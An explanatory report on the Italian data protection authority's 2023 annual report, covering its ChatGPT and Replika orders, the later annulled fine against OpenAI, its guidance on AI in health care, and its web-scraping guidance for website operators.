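# The Italian data protection authority's 2023 annual report on artificial intelligence, web scraping and the EU AI Act

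## The report, the authority that wrote it and the law it applies

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali is Italy's independent data protection authority. It enforces the law on what companies, public bodies and individuals may do with information about people, and it sends Parliament a report on its work every year. The report on 2023 matters for AI regulation because that year the Garante temporarily barred two chatbots, ChatGPT and Replika, from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, presented the report to Parliament on 3 July 2024.

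Europe had no general law on AI in 2023. The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, came a year later. The Garante worked with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a 2016 law on personal data that never mentions artificial intelligence. The report records how far the Garante got in regulating AI under that law.

Parliament elects the Garante's board, which makes the formal decisions and had four members in 2023. At the end of that year, the Garante's office had 151 staff and 14 more people on contract. The authority spent about 38 million euros that year. In its annual report, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (2024) said its staff and resources were still insufficient.

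Article 154(1)(e) of the Italian privacy code, Legislative Decree 196 of 2003, requires the Garante to report, and the report cites it on its cover. The underlying rule is Article 59 of the GDPR, which requires every national data protection authority to write a yearly report, send it to parliament and government, and publish it. Because the GDPR bars governments from giving such an authority instructions, the report is one of the few occasions on which elected politicians can see how it has used its powers. The courts provide another check, and in 2023 the Garante dealt with 75 court challenges to its decisions.

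### Personal data, legal bases and powers

Personal data are any information about an identified or identifiable person, such as a name, a medical record or a forum post that somebody could trace to its writer. Processing covers almost anything one can do with such data, including collecting and storing them. The controller is the person or body that decides why and how to process the data.

A controller needs a legal basis, which must be one of the six grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not override. The controller must also tell people what it does with their data, collect no more than it needs and keep the data accurate. It needs a further justification for sensitive data, such as health data.

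A small case from the Garante's report shows how the law applies. A homeowner had installed an outdoor camera that filmed a playground and a square and could record sound. The images and voices were personal data, and the owner was the controller. The only plausible legal basis was a legitimate interest in security, but the owner had not shown any actual danger that would justify filming a public place. By the time of the decision, in October 2023, the owner had replaced the camera with one that filmed only the entrance of the house, and the Garante issued a reprimand. A company that copies millions of web pages to train a language model is in the same legal position as that owner, but on a much larger scale.

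Issuing a reprimand is one of the milder powers that Article 58(2) of the GDPR gives to data protection authorities. The statistical tables at the end of the report show how often the Garante used each power in 2023.

| Power | Times used in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Warning that planned processing is likely to break the law | 8 |
| Reprimand for a violation | 65 |
| Order to satisfy a person's request, such as access to their data | 25 |
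| Order to bring processing into line with the GDPR | 46 |
| Order to tell people about a data breach | 3 |
| Temporary or definitive limit on processing, including a ban | 62 |
| Order to correct or erase data, and related measures | 21 |
| Fine | 166 |

Warnings concern planned data processing. In the speech, Stanzione singled out one to Worldcoin, a project that offered people cryptocurrency in return for a scan of their iris. Fines punish past violations and can reach 20 million euros or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For AI, the limit on processing has mattered most so far, and the Garante used it against ChatGPT and Replika. The Garante can impose this limit urgently, before it has finished investigating, and an online service barred from processing the data of people in Italy can hardly operate there.

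The Garante often cannot act alone. It and the other national authorities sit on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which writes common guidelines and settles disputes between authorities by binding decision. The EDPB's highlights for 2025 include guidelines on blockchain and on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), and an opinion on data transfers to the United Kingdom (EDPB, 2026). Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a single lead authority supervises a company's cross-border processing. This is the authority of the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment, which for many of the large American platforms is Ireland.

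In May 2023 the Irish authority fined Facebook's owner, Meta, 1.2 billion euros over Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States, the largest GDPR fine up to that time. Other authorities had objected to the Irish authority's draft decision, and in April the EDPB told it to add a fine. The Garante had a say in the outcome but did not lead the case, which is its usual role. Of the 301 final decisions in European cooperation procedures that it counted for 2023, it was the lead authority in 7 and a "concerned" authority in 285. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so any national authority may proceed against it directly, as the Garante did with the maker of ChatGPT.

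### Three texts under one name

People who quote "the 2023 report" may be quoting any of three texts.

One is the speech, *Regolare il futuro* ("Regulating the future") (Stanzione, 2024). It exists in two versions, a shorter one that circulated in the press and a longer one at the front of the parliamentary print. In the part on AI, only the longer version has the passages on the Garante's web-scraping guidance, its ten-point guidance for AI in health care and the EDPB's ChatGPT task force.

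Another is the Garante's *Relazione sull'attività 2023*, a four-page press summary from the same day. The third is the report itself, which runs to about 270 pages and has 25 chapters followed by statistical tables, with an English summary printed beside the Italian introduction. It went to the Chamber of Deputies on 26 July 2024, more than three weeks after the speech. The Chamber printed the speech and the report as one document, so it is easy to mistake a sentence from one for a sentence from the other.

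AI fills roughly ten pages of the report proper. The introduction names it, with digitalisation and Italy's post-pandemic recovery plan, as one of three new elements in the year's work. After that there are three main passages:

- Section 5.2 sets out the guidance on AI in health care.
- Section 12.7 covers the two chatbot cases and the start of an inquiry into web scraping, the automated mass collection of data from web pages, here to train generative AI.
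- Chapter 16 is mostly about the AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and a round of international meetings.

In section 12.7, the Garante refers to ChatGPT and Replika without naming them. It writes of a US company with a well-known conversational model and of another whose chatbot creates a "virtual friend".

The report stops earlier than the longer speech and the press summary. In the report, the scraping inquiry, which the Garante opened on 21 December 2023, is still running and due to end in 2024. Only the speech and the press summary mention the finished guidance and the inquiry into Sora, a model that makes short videos from a few lines of text. The report could not have covered the Sora inquiry as an event of 2023, because OpenAI did not unveil the model until February 2024. Chapter 16 does run slightly past the end of the year. It records the European Parliament's vote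 on the AI Act of 13 March 2024 and treats the Council of Europe convention, adopted on 17 May, as still to come, so the Garante must have closed the chapter between those two dates.

### The year in figures

In 2023 the Garante's board adopted 634 decisions. The authority imposed 394 corrective or punitive measures, carried out 144 inspections, received 2,037 notifications of data breaches and collected 7,977,343 euros in fines. The breakdown of the measures in the table above adds up to 396, and the report contains no explanation for this minor discrepancy.

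The press summary and the report differ more widely on the number of replies to complaints and reports from the public, with 19,281 in the summary and 9,281 in the report. The report is almost certainly right, because its tables split the replies among the Garante's departments, from 3,388 in the one for businesses down to none in the one for artificial intelligence, and the parts add up to 9,281. The press figure looks like a typing error. The summary's figure of over 19,200 answers to enquiries from the public is also doubtful, since the report counts 15,048 contacts.

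According to the same tables, the Garante received 120,311 complaints and reports in 2023, of which one went to its AI department. That count probably reflects how the office assigned cases more than how many of them concerned AI, since the report places the chatbot cases in its chapter on internet services. The department responsible for online networks and marketing received 113,829 items, largely, it seems, about unwanted sales calls.

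The 2023 report can be compared with two later ones. The 2024 figures come from the Garante's *Relazione annuale 2024* (2025), and the 2025 figures come from its July 2026 press summary, *Relazione sull'attività 2025*.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board decisions | 634 | 835 | 807 |
| Corrective or punitive measures | 394 | 468 | 506 |
| Inspections | 144 | 130 | 130 |
| Data breach notifications | 2,037 | 2,204 | 2,415 |
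| Fines collected (euros) | 8.0 million | 24.4 million | over 37 million |

Fine revenue more than quadrupled in two years, while the number of measures rose by less than a third. This doesn't show a crackdown on AI, because money collected in one year can stem from violations in earlier years, and in its summary for 2025 the Garante linked its heavy fines to aggressive telemarketing, above all by energy companies. Replies to the public are even harder to compare. For 2024 the Garante counted 4,090 replies to complaints and 93,877 to less formal reports, together about ten times the total for 2023. The most likely explanation is a change in how the Garante counts replies, since it had already received more than 120,000 items in 2023.

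AI has since moved to the start of these documents. The Garante opened its report on 2024 with AI, which it described as pervading virtually every activity. The summary for 2025 begins with an order against the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek, followed by measures on deepfakes.

### What the speech argues

Stanzione argued that the Garante could act on ChatGPT, Sora and Replika without any AI law because the core of AI is the processing of personal data, both to train algorithms and to make automated decisions. On this view, data protection law already governs the core of AI and will continue to do so now that the AI Act exists. Stanzione used the same reasoning to support the Garante's bid to supervise the AI Act in Italy.

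In the longer version of the speech, Stanzione also said the law already requires that people can know when an algorithm is at work, that it does not discriminate, that the controller informs users, and that the data are accurate and representative. The GDPR plainly requires transparency and accuracy. In section 5.2 of the report, the Garante bases the rule against algorithmic discrimination on both the GDPR and recent rulings of the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court.

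The duty to keep personal data accurate best illustrates the argument. The government had drafted a decree under which businesses could settle their tax in advance, and one phrase in it might have let the tax authorities assess risk from data scraped off the web. The Garante asked the government to remove the phrase. Stanzione reasoned that scraped data are often wrong and that an algorithm trained on wrong data multiplies the errors, which would give the state a false picture of what people can pay. An old rule about personal data thus dealt with a defect in an AI system before anyone had built the system.

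The argument holds up well as an account of what happened in 2023. Large language models learn from text that is full of information about people, and the definition of personal data is broad enough to cover it. The AI Act also expressly leaves data protection law intact. The weak point is the word "core", because the fact that a great deal of AI involves personal data does not show that most of what can go wrong with AI does. The speech itself gives several counterexamples.

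Stanzione praised AI for discovering new drug molecules. Such a system can work without personal data, in which case the GDPR would not apply even if someone used it to design a poison. Stanzione also cited an estimate that AI could replace 85 million jobs and create 97 million. Employers can replace staff with AI without breaking any rule on personal data. A section of the speech deals with AI in war, including Lavender, a system for identifying targets in Gaza. Lavender processes data about people, but the GDPR does not apply to a foreign army, and it excludes national security even within the EU.

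Article 22 of the GDPR, its special rule on automated decisions, applies only when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. If an official genuinely weighs an algorithm's advice before deciding, Article 22 generally does not apply, but the rest of the GDPR still does.

In chapter 16 of the report, the Garante describes the duties that the AI Act adds, which give a fair idea of what data protection law lacks. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks to health and safety, keep automatic logs and make their systems robust and secure against attack. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them for systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply whether or not a system handles personal data. The Garante also claims less in that chapter than its president does. It says that AI and personal data are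 closely connected, and that data protection law covers the processing of personal data by AI systems or to train them.

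## The ChatGPT inquiry, from the 2023 block to the annulled fine

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers. OpenAI, the American company that runs the chatbot, traced the fault to a bug in an open-source software library and fixed it the same day. OpenAI counted 440 people in Italy who might have been affected. The Garante learned of the fault from the press and opened an inquiry on its own initiative.

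### The block and the conditions for lifting it

On 30 March Stanzione issued an urgent order, no. 112, that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The order had little to do with the bug. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its later decision to fine OpenAI, lists the four grounds, which all concerned how ChatGPT worked on an ordinary day:

- OpenAI did not properly inform its users, or the other people whose data it had collected.
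- It had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, so the data were inaccurate.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13, and children could get unsuitable answers.

OpenAI offered to cooperate. On 11 April the Garante suspended the block by order no. 114, on nine conditions. OpenAI had to:

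1. publish a notice explaining to users and non-users how it used their data for training, and what rights they had;
2. give people in Italy, whether or not they used ChatGPT, a tool to object to its use of data obtained from third parties;
3. give the same people a tool to correct false data about them, or to have the data erased if correction was technically impossible;
4. put a link to the notice where people would see it before signing up, and show it to existing users when they returned;
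5. drop contract as its legal basis for training on users' data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead;
6. if it chose legitimate interest, give users an easy way to object to training on their conversations;
7. ask all users in Italy their age and turn away minors;
8. submit a plan by 31 May for real age checks, to start by 30 September, that would keep out children under 13 and older minors without a parent's consent;
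9. run an information campaign by 15 May on radio and television, in newspapers and online, with content agreed with the Garante.

The deadline for the first seven was 30 April.

The fifth condition matters most for the law on AI training. The Garante restated it in its 2024 decision without explaining why it had ruled out contract as a legal basis, but elsewhere in the decision it cited the EDPB's test for that basis. A controller must show that a valid contract exists and that the processing is objectively necessary to perform it. Training on conversations probably fails the necessity requirement, because ChatGPT can answer a question without being trained on it. People whose words are on the web but who have never used ChatGPT have no contract with OpenAI.

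The Garante left the choice between consent and legitimate interest to OpenAI because the GDPR makes the controller responsible for picking a legal basis and being able to justify it. A company that relies on consent has to ask people before using their data. One that relies on legitimate interest can start without asking if it has weighed its interest against people's rights, but it must let them object. OpenAI chose legitimate interest. It told the Garante that over 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and nobody could realistically ask everyone who appears there.

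On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. New users now had to enter a date of birth, and those aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent agreed. OpenAI later hired Yoti to run stricter checks, which estimate a user's age from a selfie or read it from an identity document. OpenAI also said it would correct false statements about a person where it could, and would otherwise stop the model from giving out that person's information.

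For the campaign, OpenAI arranged an interview with its chief technology officer in *La Repubblica*, bought space in two newspapers, put up a web page and proposed a joint video, without first agreeing the content with the Garante. The Garante expressed "strong opposition" on 18 May. When OpenAI then offered messages on radio and television, the Garante found the plans too weak to reach the public.

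The annual report's account ends at about this point. In section 12.7 the Garante wrote that its inquiry was continuing, partly within a special task force that the EDPB had created on 13 April 2023 to coordinate the growing number of national inquiries into ChatGPT. In its report of May 2024 the task force observed that OpenAI processed data to train a model, not necessarily to provide accurate information, but that users would probably take the answers as accurate. OpenAI therefore had to warn users how unreliable the answers could be, and it still had to comply with the duty of accuracy.

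These views were only preliminary, as the law professor Theodore Christakis pointed out in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). He also drew attention to a footnote in the task force's report, according to which pending cases about continuing violations should go to the Irish authority now that OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland. The later dispute over the Italian fine was about whether the same applied to violations that had already ended.

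### The Replika case

The Garante had blocked Replika, the "virtual friend" made by the American company Luka, before it blocked ChatGPT. On 2 February 2023 it barred Luka from processing the data of people in Italy because Luka's privacy notice lacked essential information, the company had no adequate legal basis, and it did not check ages at registration or afterwards. The Garante cited the same three grounds against ChatGPT and added a fourth, inaccuracy.

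The Replika block lasted until 22 June, far longer than the twelve days OpenAI waited for its block to be suspended. The conditions for Luka were mainly about children. It had to put an age gate on every registration page, with a "cooling-off period" so that a child who was turned away could not simply try again with another birth date. It also had to update its privacy notice, make it easy for people to exercise their rights, and submit plans for keeping out under-18s and for letting users report inappropriate content. The Garante suggested that the plan for keeping out under-18s might include software that analyses users' language and shuts out those who seem to be minors. The inquiry was still open when the Garante wrote its annual report. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka 5 million euros.

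### The charges against OpenAI and the fine

The Garante formally charged OpenAI on 26 January 2024. OpenAI replied in writing on 11 March and at a hearing in April. In decision no. 755 of 2 November 2024, the Garante found five violations and referred a sixth matter, the inaccurate answers, to Ireland.

OpenAI's broadest defence was that the GDPR had not applied to it at the start. The company had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, and argued that the law began to apply only once people in the EU discovered and used it as a service. The Garante replied that the law's application depends on whether a company intends to offer a service to people in the EU, not on when they find it. It said OpenAI had shown that intention from the first day by making a free, easy-to-use online service available to the whole world.

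OpenAI said it had notified the Irish authority of the bug within the 72 hours the GDPR allows, and had assumed the Irish regulator would tell the other authorities. It was about to open an Irish subsidiary at the time. The Garante answered that the subsidiary did not yet exist, so OpenAI should have notified the authority of every country with affected users.

OpenAI said it began documenting legitimate interest as its legal basis on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February. The Garante considered this too late, because a controller must identify its legal basis before it starts processing data. It found that OpenAI could not prove it had identified any basis before the launch. It left the question of whether legitimate interest was a valid basis for training to the Irish authority.

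OpenAI's privacy policy was only in English, and people could not easily read it before they signed up. It contained no information for non-users of ChatGPT about training. OpenAI pointed to more than 170 posts, papers and notices it had published since 2016, and to a pop-up warning that its trainers might read conversations to improve its systems. The Garante thought it very unlikely that an ordinary person would look for research papers to learn what OpenAI did with their data. It also held that users could not tell from phrases like "improve the services" that their conversations would train a model.

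OpenAI argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required age verification, that it did not aim ChatGPT at children, and that it already filtered harmful content. The Garante replied that OpenAI's own terms required users aged 13 to 17 to have a parent's permission. OpenAI relied on a contract as the legal basis for running the service (as opposed to training), and without any check it could not show that its contracts with minors were valid. The Garante dropped a related charge about children's consent because consent was not the legal basis OpenAI relied on.

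OpenAI described the failed campaign as a misunderstanding and said it had had about a month and no marketing department. The Garante replied that the order required OpenAI to agree the campaign with the authority, which it had not done, and that a few newspaper items could not reach the general public, least of all people who had never used ChatGPT.

On accuracy, OpenAI cited its warnings to users, its work on better models, and a November 2023 study that found its rate of invented answers among the lowest. The Garante did not rule on this point because it considered the problem unsolved and ongoing, and therefore a matter for the Irish data protection authority.

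| Matter | When the Garante considered the violation complete | Fine (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to notify it of the data breach | 23 March 2023 | 320,000 |
| No proof of a legal basis identified before launch | 30 November 2022 | 9 million, together with the next two |
| Inadequate information for users and non-users | 30 November 2022 | see above |
| No age checks | 30 November 2022 | see above |
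| Failure to run the campaign as ordered | 15 May 2023 | 5.68 million |
| Inaccurate answers about people | Still continuing | None; sent to Ireland |

The fine totalled 15 million euros, about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023. The Garante judged the group of three violations serious. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and the training data might concern anyone in the country whose information was on the open web. The Garante found gross negligence, but counted OpenAI's later improvements in its favour. It also ordered a new information campaign, this time for six months and with the Garante's prior approval. OpenAI could have closed the matter by paying half the fine within sixty days, but went to court instead.

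### Why the Rome court annulled the decision

In March 2025 the court in Rome suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. Filing the case had already automatically suspended the order to run the campaign. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), sitting with a single judge, annulled the whole decision. The judge accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the Garante was no longer the competent authority, and did not examine the other nine. No court has therefore decided in this case whether training ChatGPT was lawful, or whether OpenAI should have checked its users' ages.

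The judge began with the GDPR's one-stop shop, under which Article 56 assigns a cross-border case to the lead authority. The outcome therefore depended on when OpenAI had acquired an establishment in the EU. OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug, but the Irish authority formally recognised it as an establishment only on 15 February 2024. Before that date OpenAI had no lead authority, and the judge accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its proceedings in January 2024, but the Garante imposed the fine more than eight months after the recognition.

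The GDPR has no explicit rule for a company that acquires an establishment during a case. In Opinion 8/2019, which the French and Swedish authorities had requested, the EDPB concluded that the company then benefits from the one-stop shop and that any pending proceeding moves to the new lead authority, provided the change comes before the final decision. The opinion is not legislation, but the judge treated it as an authoritative guide. On 15 February 2024 the Garante had not yet taken a final decision, so it should have sent the whole case to Ireland at once.

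The case therefore already belonged with the Irish data protection authority when Stanzione presented the annual report on 3 July 2024. Section 12.7 of the report was accurate for 2023 but did not mention Ireland in connection with ChatGPT.

The Garante relied on the same opinion but read it differently. In its view, a case moves only if the violation is still going on, either as one act that lasts over time or as a series of similar acts. It would keep any violation completed before 15 February 2024, and it had sent Ireland only the rest. Its main support was paragraph 16 of the opinion, where the EDPB wrote that the questions before it mainly concerned continuing violations.

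The Tribunale di Roma rejected this for several reasons. The EDPB wrote "mainly" because a company is more likely to change its establishment during a case about a long violation, and the word does not limit the rule to such cases. The distinction would also make competence uncertain, because lawyers can disagree on whether a violation is complete. A court would have to examine the violation before it knew whether the authority had been entitled to do so. One company could also end up before two authorities for different parts of the same conduct, as had happened here.

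The Garante's decision illustrates the uncertainty. It classed the missing information and the missing age checks as violations that were complete on 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out. But when it calculated the fine, it described them as lasting from that day until its intervention on 30 March 2023. The Garante could still say that the violations were over by February 2024, but it had not classified them as clearly as its argument required.

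The Garante had also argued that the law in force at the time of a violation should govern it. The judge replied that the facts had changed but the law had not. Other national authorities had meanwhile handed their OpenAI files to the Irish authority. The GDPR lets a national authority act in purely local cases, in emergencies, or when the lead authority declines a case, but none of these exceptions applied.

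The judgment concerns only decision no. 755 and does not affect the 2023 orders, which had most of the practical effect. Cross-Border Data Forum credits the block with leading, within weeks, to a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training, and age checks.

### The dispute over the ruling

After the court published its reasons in May 2026, Christakis and the data protection lawyer Giulio Monga criticised the judgment in *Establish, Then Escape?* (Christakis and Monga, 2026). They argue that the judge took the case away from the Garante without showing that another authority could take it over. A lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI's conduct was over before it had one. The clearest example is the unreported data breach, because OpenAI had to notify it by 23 March 2023, the day before the Irish company came into existence, and no authority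 can punish that omission if the Irish one cannot.

They apply the same reasoning to DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot, which a dozen European authorities are investigating in parallel because its maker has no establishment in the EU. If the company opened one and obtained recognition for it a month before the first fine, all the pending national cases would end, and the new lead authority might have no power over earlier conduct.

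The Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm takes the opposite view in *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026). It argues that the case file "merely changes hands", and that companies and authorities gain a test that depends on a date instead of a debatable legal category. The firm also places the judgment in a consistent line of rulings by the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases. This last argument is weaker because the two rulings the firm cites tied the Garante's powers to a company or a stable organisation in Italy. OpenAI had neither in January 2024, and the judge still accepted that the Garante could open proceedings.

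The wording of the EDPB's opinion seems to support the judge. It refers to any pending proceeding, and the EDPB chose the final decision as the cut-off partly to avoid cases in which no authority considers itself the lead. This suggests that Ireland takes over responsibility for the earlier conduct along with the case. But an EDPB opinion cannot grant a power that the GDPR does not, and the judge did not examine whether the GDPR gives Ireland power over that conduct. Christakis and Monga consider the point unsettled and think the EU's Court of Justice may need to decide it.

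Another worry is that a foreign company could launch in Europe without an establishment, wait to see which authorities open cases, and then choose its regulator before any of them finishes. The EDPB would require the establishment to be real, and national authorities would keep their emergency powers. Even so, ADVANT Nctm itself tells companies that their choice of country, and how fast they obtain recognition there, are a "strategic lever" for managing risk.

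The judgment is a first-instance ruling that the Garante can challenge in the Court of Cassation. In March 2026, the Garante said it could not decide whether to appeal before seeing the court's reasons. An appeal was still possible in June, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026).

The Irish authority has had the question of legitimate interest and the complaint about inaccurate answers since the Garante referred them in November 2024. ADVANT Nctm writes that the Irish authority will "presumably" take up the other charges too. So far, the authority has relied more on pressure than on fines in AI cases. In June 2024 it got Meta to pause training on Europeans' public posts for nearly a year, and that August it went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using such posts to train the chatbot Grok. The case ended when X agreed to stop permanently.

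## Guidance on AI in health care and on web scraping

The Garante blocked ChatGPT and Replika when they already had users in Italy, but in health care it tried to set conditions earlier. In September 2023 it adopted a decalogue, ten points of guidance for building national health services with AI. It published the decalogue on 10 October and sent it to the central and local health authorities so that they could bring projects already under way into line with it.

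### The ten points on health care

Section 5.2 of the Garante's *Relazione 2023*, the annual report, has the points in this order:

1. A public body that uses AI on health data in the public interest needs a national law that expressly allows it and protects patients.
2. Designers must build data protection into the system from the start and keep the processing proportionate to its purpose.
3. The authorities must settle who is the controller for what, since many bodies may use one national system for different purposes.
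4. People must be able to know how the algorithm works, it must not decide alone, and it must not discriminate.
5. An impact assessment must come before any centralised national system.
6. The data must be accurate and up to date, because errors can make the care itself worse.
7. The system needs a precise description of its logic, the metrics used to train and evaluate it, the checks for bias and the corrections that followed. It must also be possible to trace what each authorised user did.
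8. Automated decision-making must be transparent and fair.
9. Highly qualified humans must supervise the system.
10. Validation of the algorithm should ensure that it improves the health service without social or ethical harm to patients, and without adverse effects on professional liability.

The health ministry might, for example, want a system that goes through the hospital stays, prescriptions and test results of everyone in Italy and sends each family doctor a list of patients likely to develop diabetes. Under point 1, the ministry would first need a legal provision that names this use of AI and sets safeguards, even though preventing diabetes is a good cause.

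The Garante bases this point on Article 22(4) of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions that use sensitive data. That is open to question, because a doctor decides whom to call in, and Article 22 generally does not apply when a person makes the decision. But the ministry would probably need a specific provision anyway. It would also justify its use of health data on the ground of substantial public interest, which requires a basis in law. The Italian privacy code adds that the provision must specify the types of data, the permitted operations and the public interest involved.

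Using patient data for ordinary care is easier to justify than using it for the diabetes system, which would score millions of people who had never asked a doctor about diabetes. In the same chapter, the Garante notes that a doctor who makes a diagnosis remotely needs no separate consent to use the patient's data, because remote diagnosis is just another form of the doctor-patient relationship.

Article 35 of the GDPR sets out the impact assessment in point 5. The ministry would have to describe the processing, show that it is necessary, and explain the risks and how it would address them. For example, it might ask whether the system needs psychiatric records, or what would happen if an employer obtained the scores. The Garante considers an assessment necessary because such a system would process sensitive data about vulnerable people systematically, on a large scale and with new technology.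 If the risk remained high despite the safeguards, the ministry would have to consult the Garante before starting.

The three principles in point 4 come from the GDPR and from rulings of the Council of State. The best-known of these rulings, from 2019, concerned an algorithm that the education ministry had used to assign teachers to schools, in some cases far from home. For the diabetes system, the principles would mean roughly this:

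- **Knowability.** Patients can find out that the system exists and get an explanation of their score that they can understand. Publishing the source code would not be enough.
- **Non-exclusivity.** A doctor can check the score and overrule it. This is worth little if the doctor receives 300 names and has no time to look at any of them, which is why the Garante asks for highly qualified supervision in point 9.
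- **Non-discrimination.** People who rarely see a doctor have few test results on file, so the system may underestimate their risk and leave them off the list. The checks for bias in point 7 should find such errors.

The decalogue is not legally binding, but most of its points restate binding rules. The Garante adopted it under its task of making controllers aware of their duties, and describes it as preliminary. A ministry that skipped the impact assessment would break Article 35, and the Garante could order it to stop. Point 10 would be much harder to enforce because it is mostly about ethics. In the one concrete case the report mentions, the Garante opened an inquiry after press reports into a regional pilot project that was to use AI to help diagnose rare diseases.

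### What the 2025 AI law added

Italy has since passed an AI law, no. 132 of 23 September 2025 (Italian Parliament, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). Article 7 turns several of these points into law. AI may support prevention, diagnosis and treatment, but a doctor always makes the decision. Patients have a right to know that AI is in use, and AI may not be used to restrict access to care on discriminatory grounds.

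Article 8, on research, declares that processing data to develop medical AI is of substantial public interest when public or non-profit bodies, or companies working with them, carry it out. These bodies may reuse patient data without asking for new consent if direct identifiers are removed. They must notify the Garante and can start after thirty days unless it blocks them. This gives researchers the express legal provision that point 1 calls for, but it also moves much of the control from the patient to the Garante.

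The law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes in *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* that Article 9 gave the health minister 120 days to issue simplified rules on personal data in research, including research with AI. AGENAS, the national agency for regional health services, may also issue guidelines on anonymising health data and generating synthetic data.

The law also provides for an AI platform, run by AGENAS, that gives doctors non-binding suggestions. This platform is the closest thing in Italy to the invented diabetes system. In July 2026 the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali reported that its talks with the ministry and AGENAS about an AI platform for primary care had continued through 2025.

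### How websites can resist scraping

Much of the material that companies use to train generative AI is on the open web. At the end of 2023, by decision no. 621, the Garante opened an inquiry into how to protect personal data there from bulk collection. In its official notice, *Avviso di indagine conoscitiva in materia di «webscraping»*, it asked for comments on what the operators of websites and platforms were doing to protect this data and what more they could do. Both the inquiry and the resulting guidance of 20 May 2024 therefore focused on the sites.

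A scraper uses bots, which are programs that request web pages much as a browser does, follow the links to more pages and store what they find. The Garante's guidance, *Web scraping ed intelligenza artificiale generativa* (2024), suggests four kinds of measures against scraping but notes that none can stop it completely.

A site can move personal data to an area open only to registered users, so that the data are no longer public. But a scraper can still open an account and have its bot log in. The site must not demand more information from users than it needs. The Garante cites a Finnish decision against a shop that made customers create an account for a single online purchase.

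A site can prohibit scraping in its terms of service, as YouTube does, and sue a company that breaks them. The ban is mainly a deterrent, because the company already has the data by the time a court rules. If the pages were open to everyone, the company may also argue that it never agreed to the terms.

A website can monitor its traffic for visitors who request thousands of pages an hour, and it can limit how many requests it accepts from one IP address. Scrapers can evade these measures by slowing down or spreading their requests over many addresses.

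**Barriers to bots** include CAPTCHA tests, which only humans are meant to pass, and frequent changes to a page's code, which confuse bots that look for data in a fixed place. A site can show a phone number as an image, but this stops ordinary visitors from copying it and doesn't stop a scraper with text recognition. A site can also block bots by the name they send, but that name can be false.

Robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the bots that may not visit it, has since become the most legally important barrier. Websites have used it since 1994, originally to manage search engines. A site can now use it to exclude OpenAI's GPTBot. It can also add an entry called Google-Extended to keep its content out of Google's AI training without losing its place in Google's search results.

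But robots.txt is only a request, and a bot can read the pages anyway. The Garante also notes that a site that excludes only GPTBot may still end up in OpenAI's training data, because Common Crawl's bot collects pages for many purposes and AI developers then take them from its archive. It adds that some developers had not explained what their bots were for, and its example in 2024 was Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

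Some publishers have very little choice in how they limit scraping. An Italian town council must by law publish the CVs and pay of its senior officials, and the Garante's *Provvedimento del 20 maggio 2024* (2024), which adopted the guidance, left such duties unchanged. The council cannot require registration, because the 2013 transparency decree lets everyone see the pages without identifying themselves. It may not hide the pages from search engines either. It can limit the rate of requests and name the AI bots and Common Crawl's bot in robots.txt, but a developer can ignore that file and copy the CVs in seconds.

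### Why the Garante addressed the websites

The guidance leaves the work of limiting scraping to website operators, who gain nothing from being scraped. A school or local newspaper has to monitor its traffic and keep track of the names of new bots, while the company that wants the data doesn't have to change anything. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen also notes that the guidance is addressed to websites rather than scraping companies.

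The Garante gives several reasons in its decision. A site that publishes personal data is itself a controller, so it needs a legal basis and a specific purpose for publishing, and that purpose is not normally to supply third parties with training data. AI developers offer tools for excluding content, but the site has to switch them on. People also struggle to exercise their rights effectively once their data are in a generative AI system, so prevention is more useful than a later complaint.

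The Garante's measures are not mandatory, and each operator may weigh their cost, which matters most for small businesses. The Garante is not as lenient about security, and its guidance cites a 2022 decision by the Irish authority against Meta, whose badly configured Facebook and Instagram tools had let outsiders scrape the data of about 533 million Facebook users.

These are good reasons for sites to act, but they do not make sites the best place to start. The Garante acknowledges that the debate usually centres on the scrapers, and says it is offering a different perspective. It may also have focused on websites because an Italian site is easier to reach than a developer abroad.

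Scrapers keep all their duties under the GDPR, including the duty to identify a legal basis. The Garante did not say whether an AI developer can have one, because it considered that the lawfulness of scraping must be judged case by case. It had already found scraping unlawful in two cases, against the American company Clearview and the Italian phone-number site Trovanumeri, but neither was about training generative AI. In the OpenAI case, it objected that the company had not identified a legal basis in time, and left the Irish data protection authority to decide whether legitimate interest was a valid basis.

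The Garante was firmer about the draft decree on advance tax settlements, under which the state might use scraped data. A public authority needs a legal basis to use personal data, and the phrase that the Garante wanted removed might have provided one. Removing it would prevent the practice from starting. The Garante can't do the same with a private company, which can invoke legitimate interest without any statute that mentions scraping.

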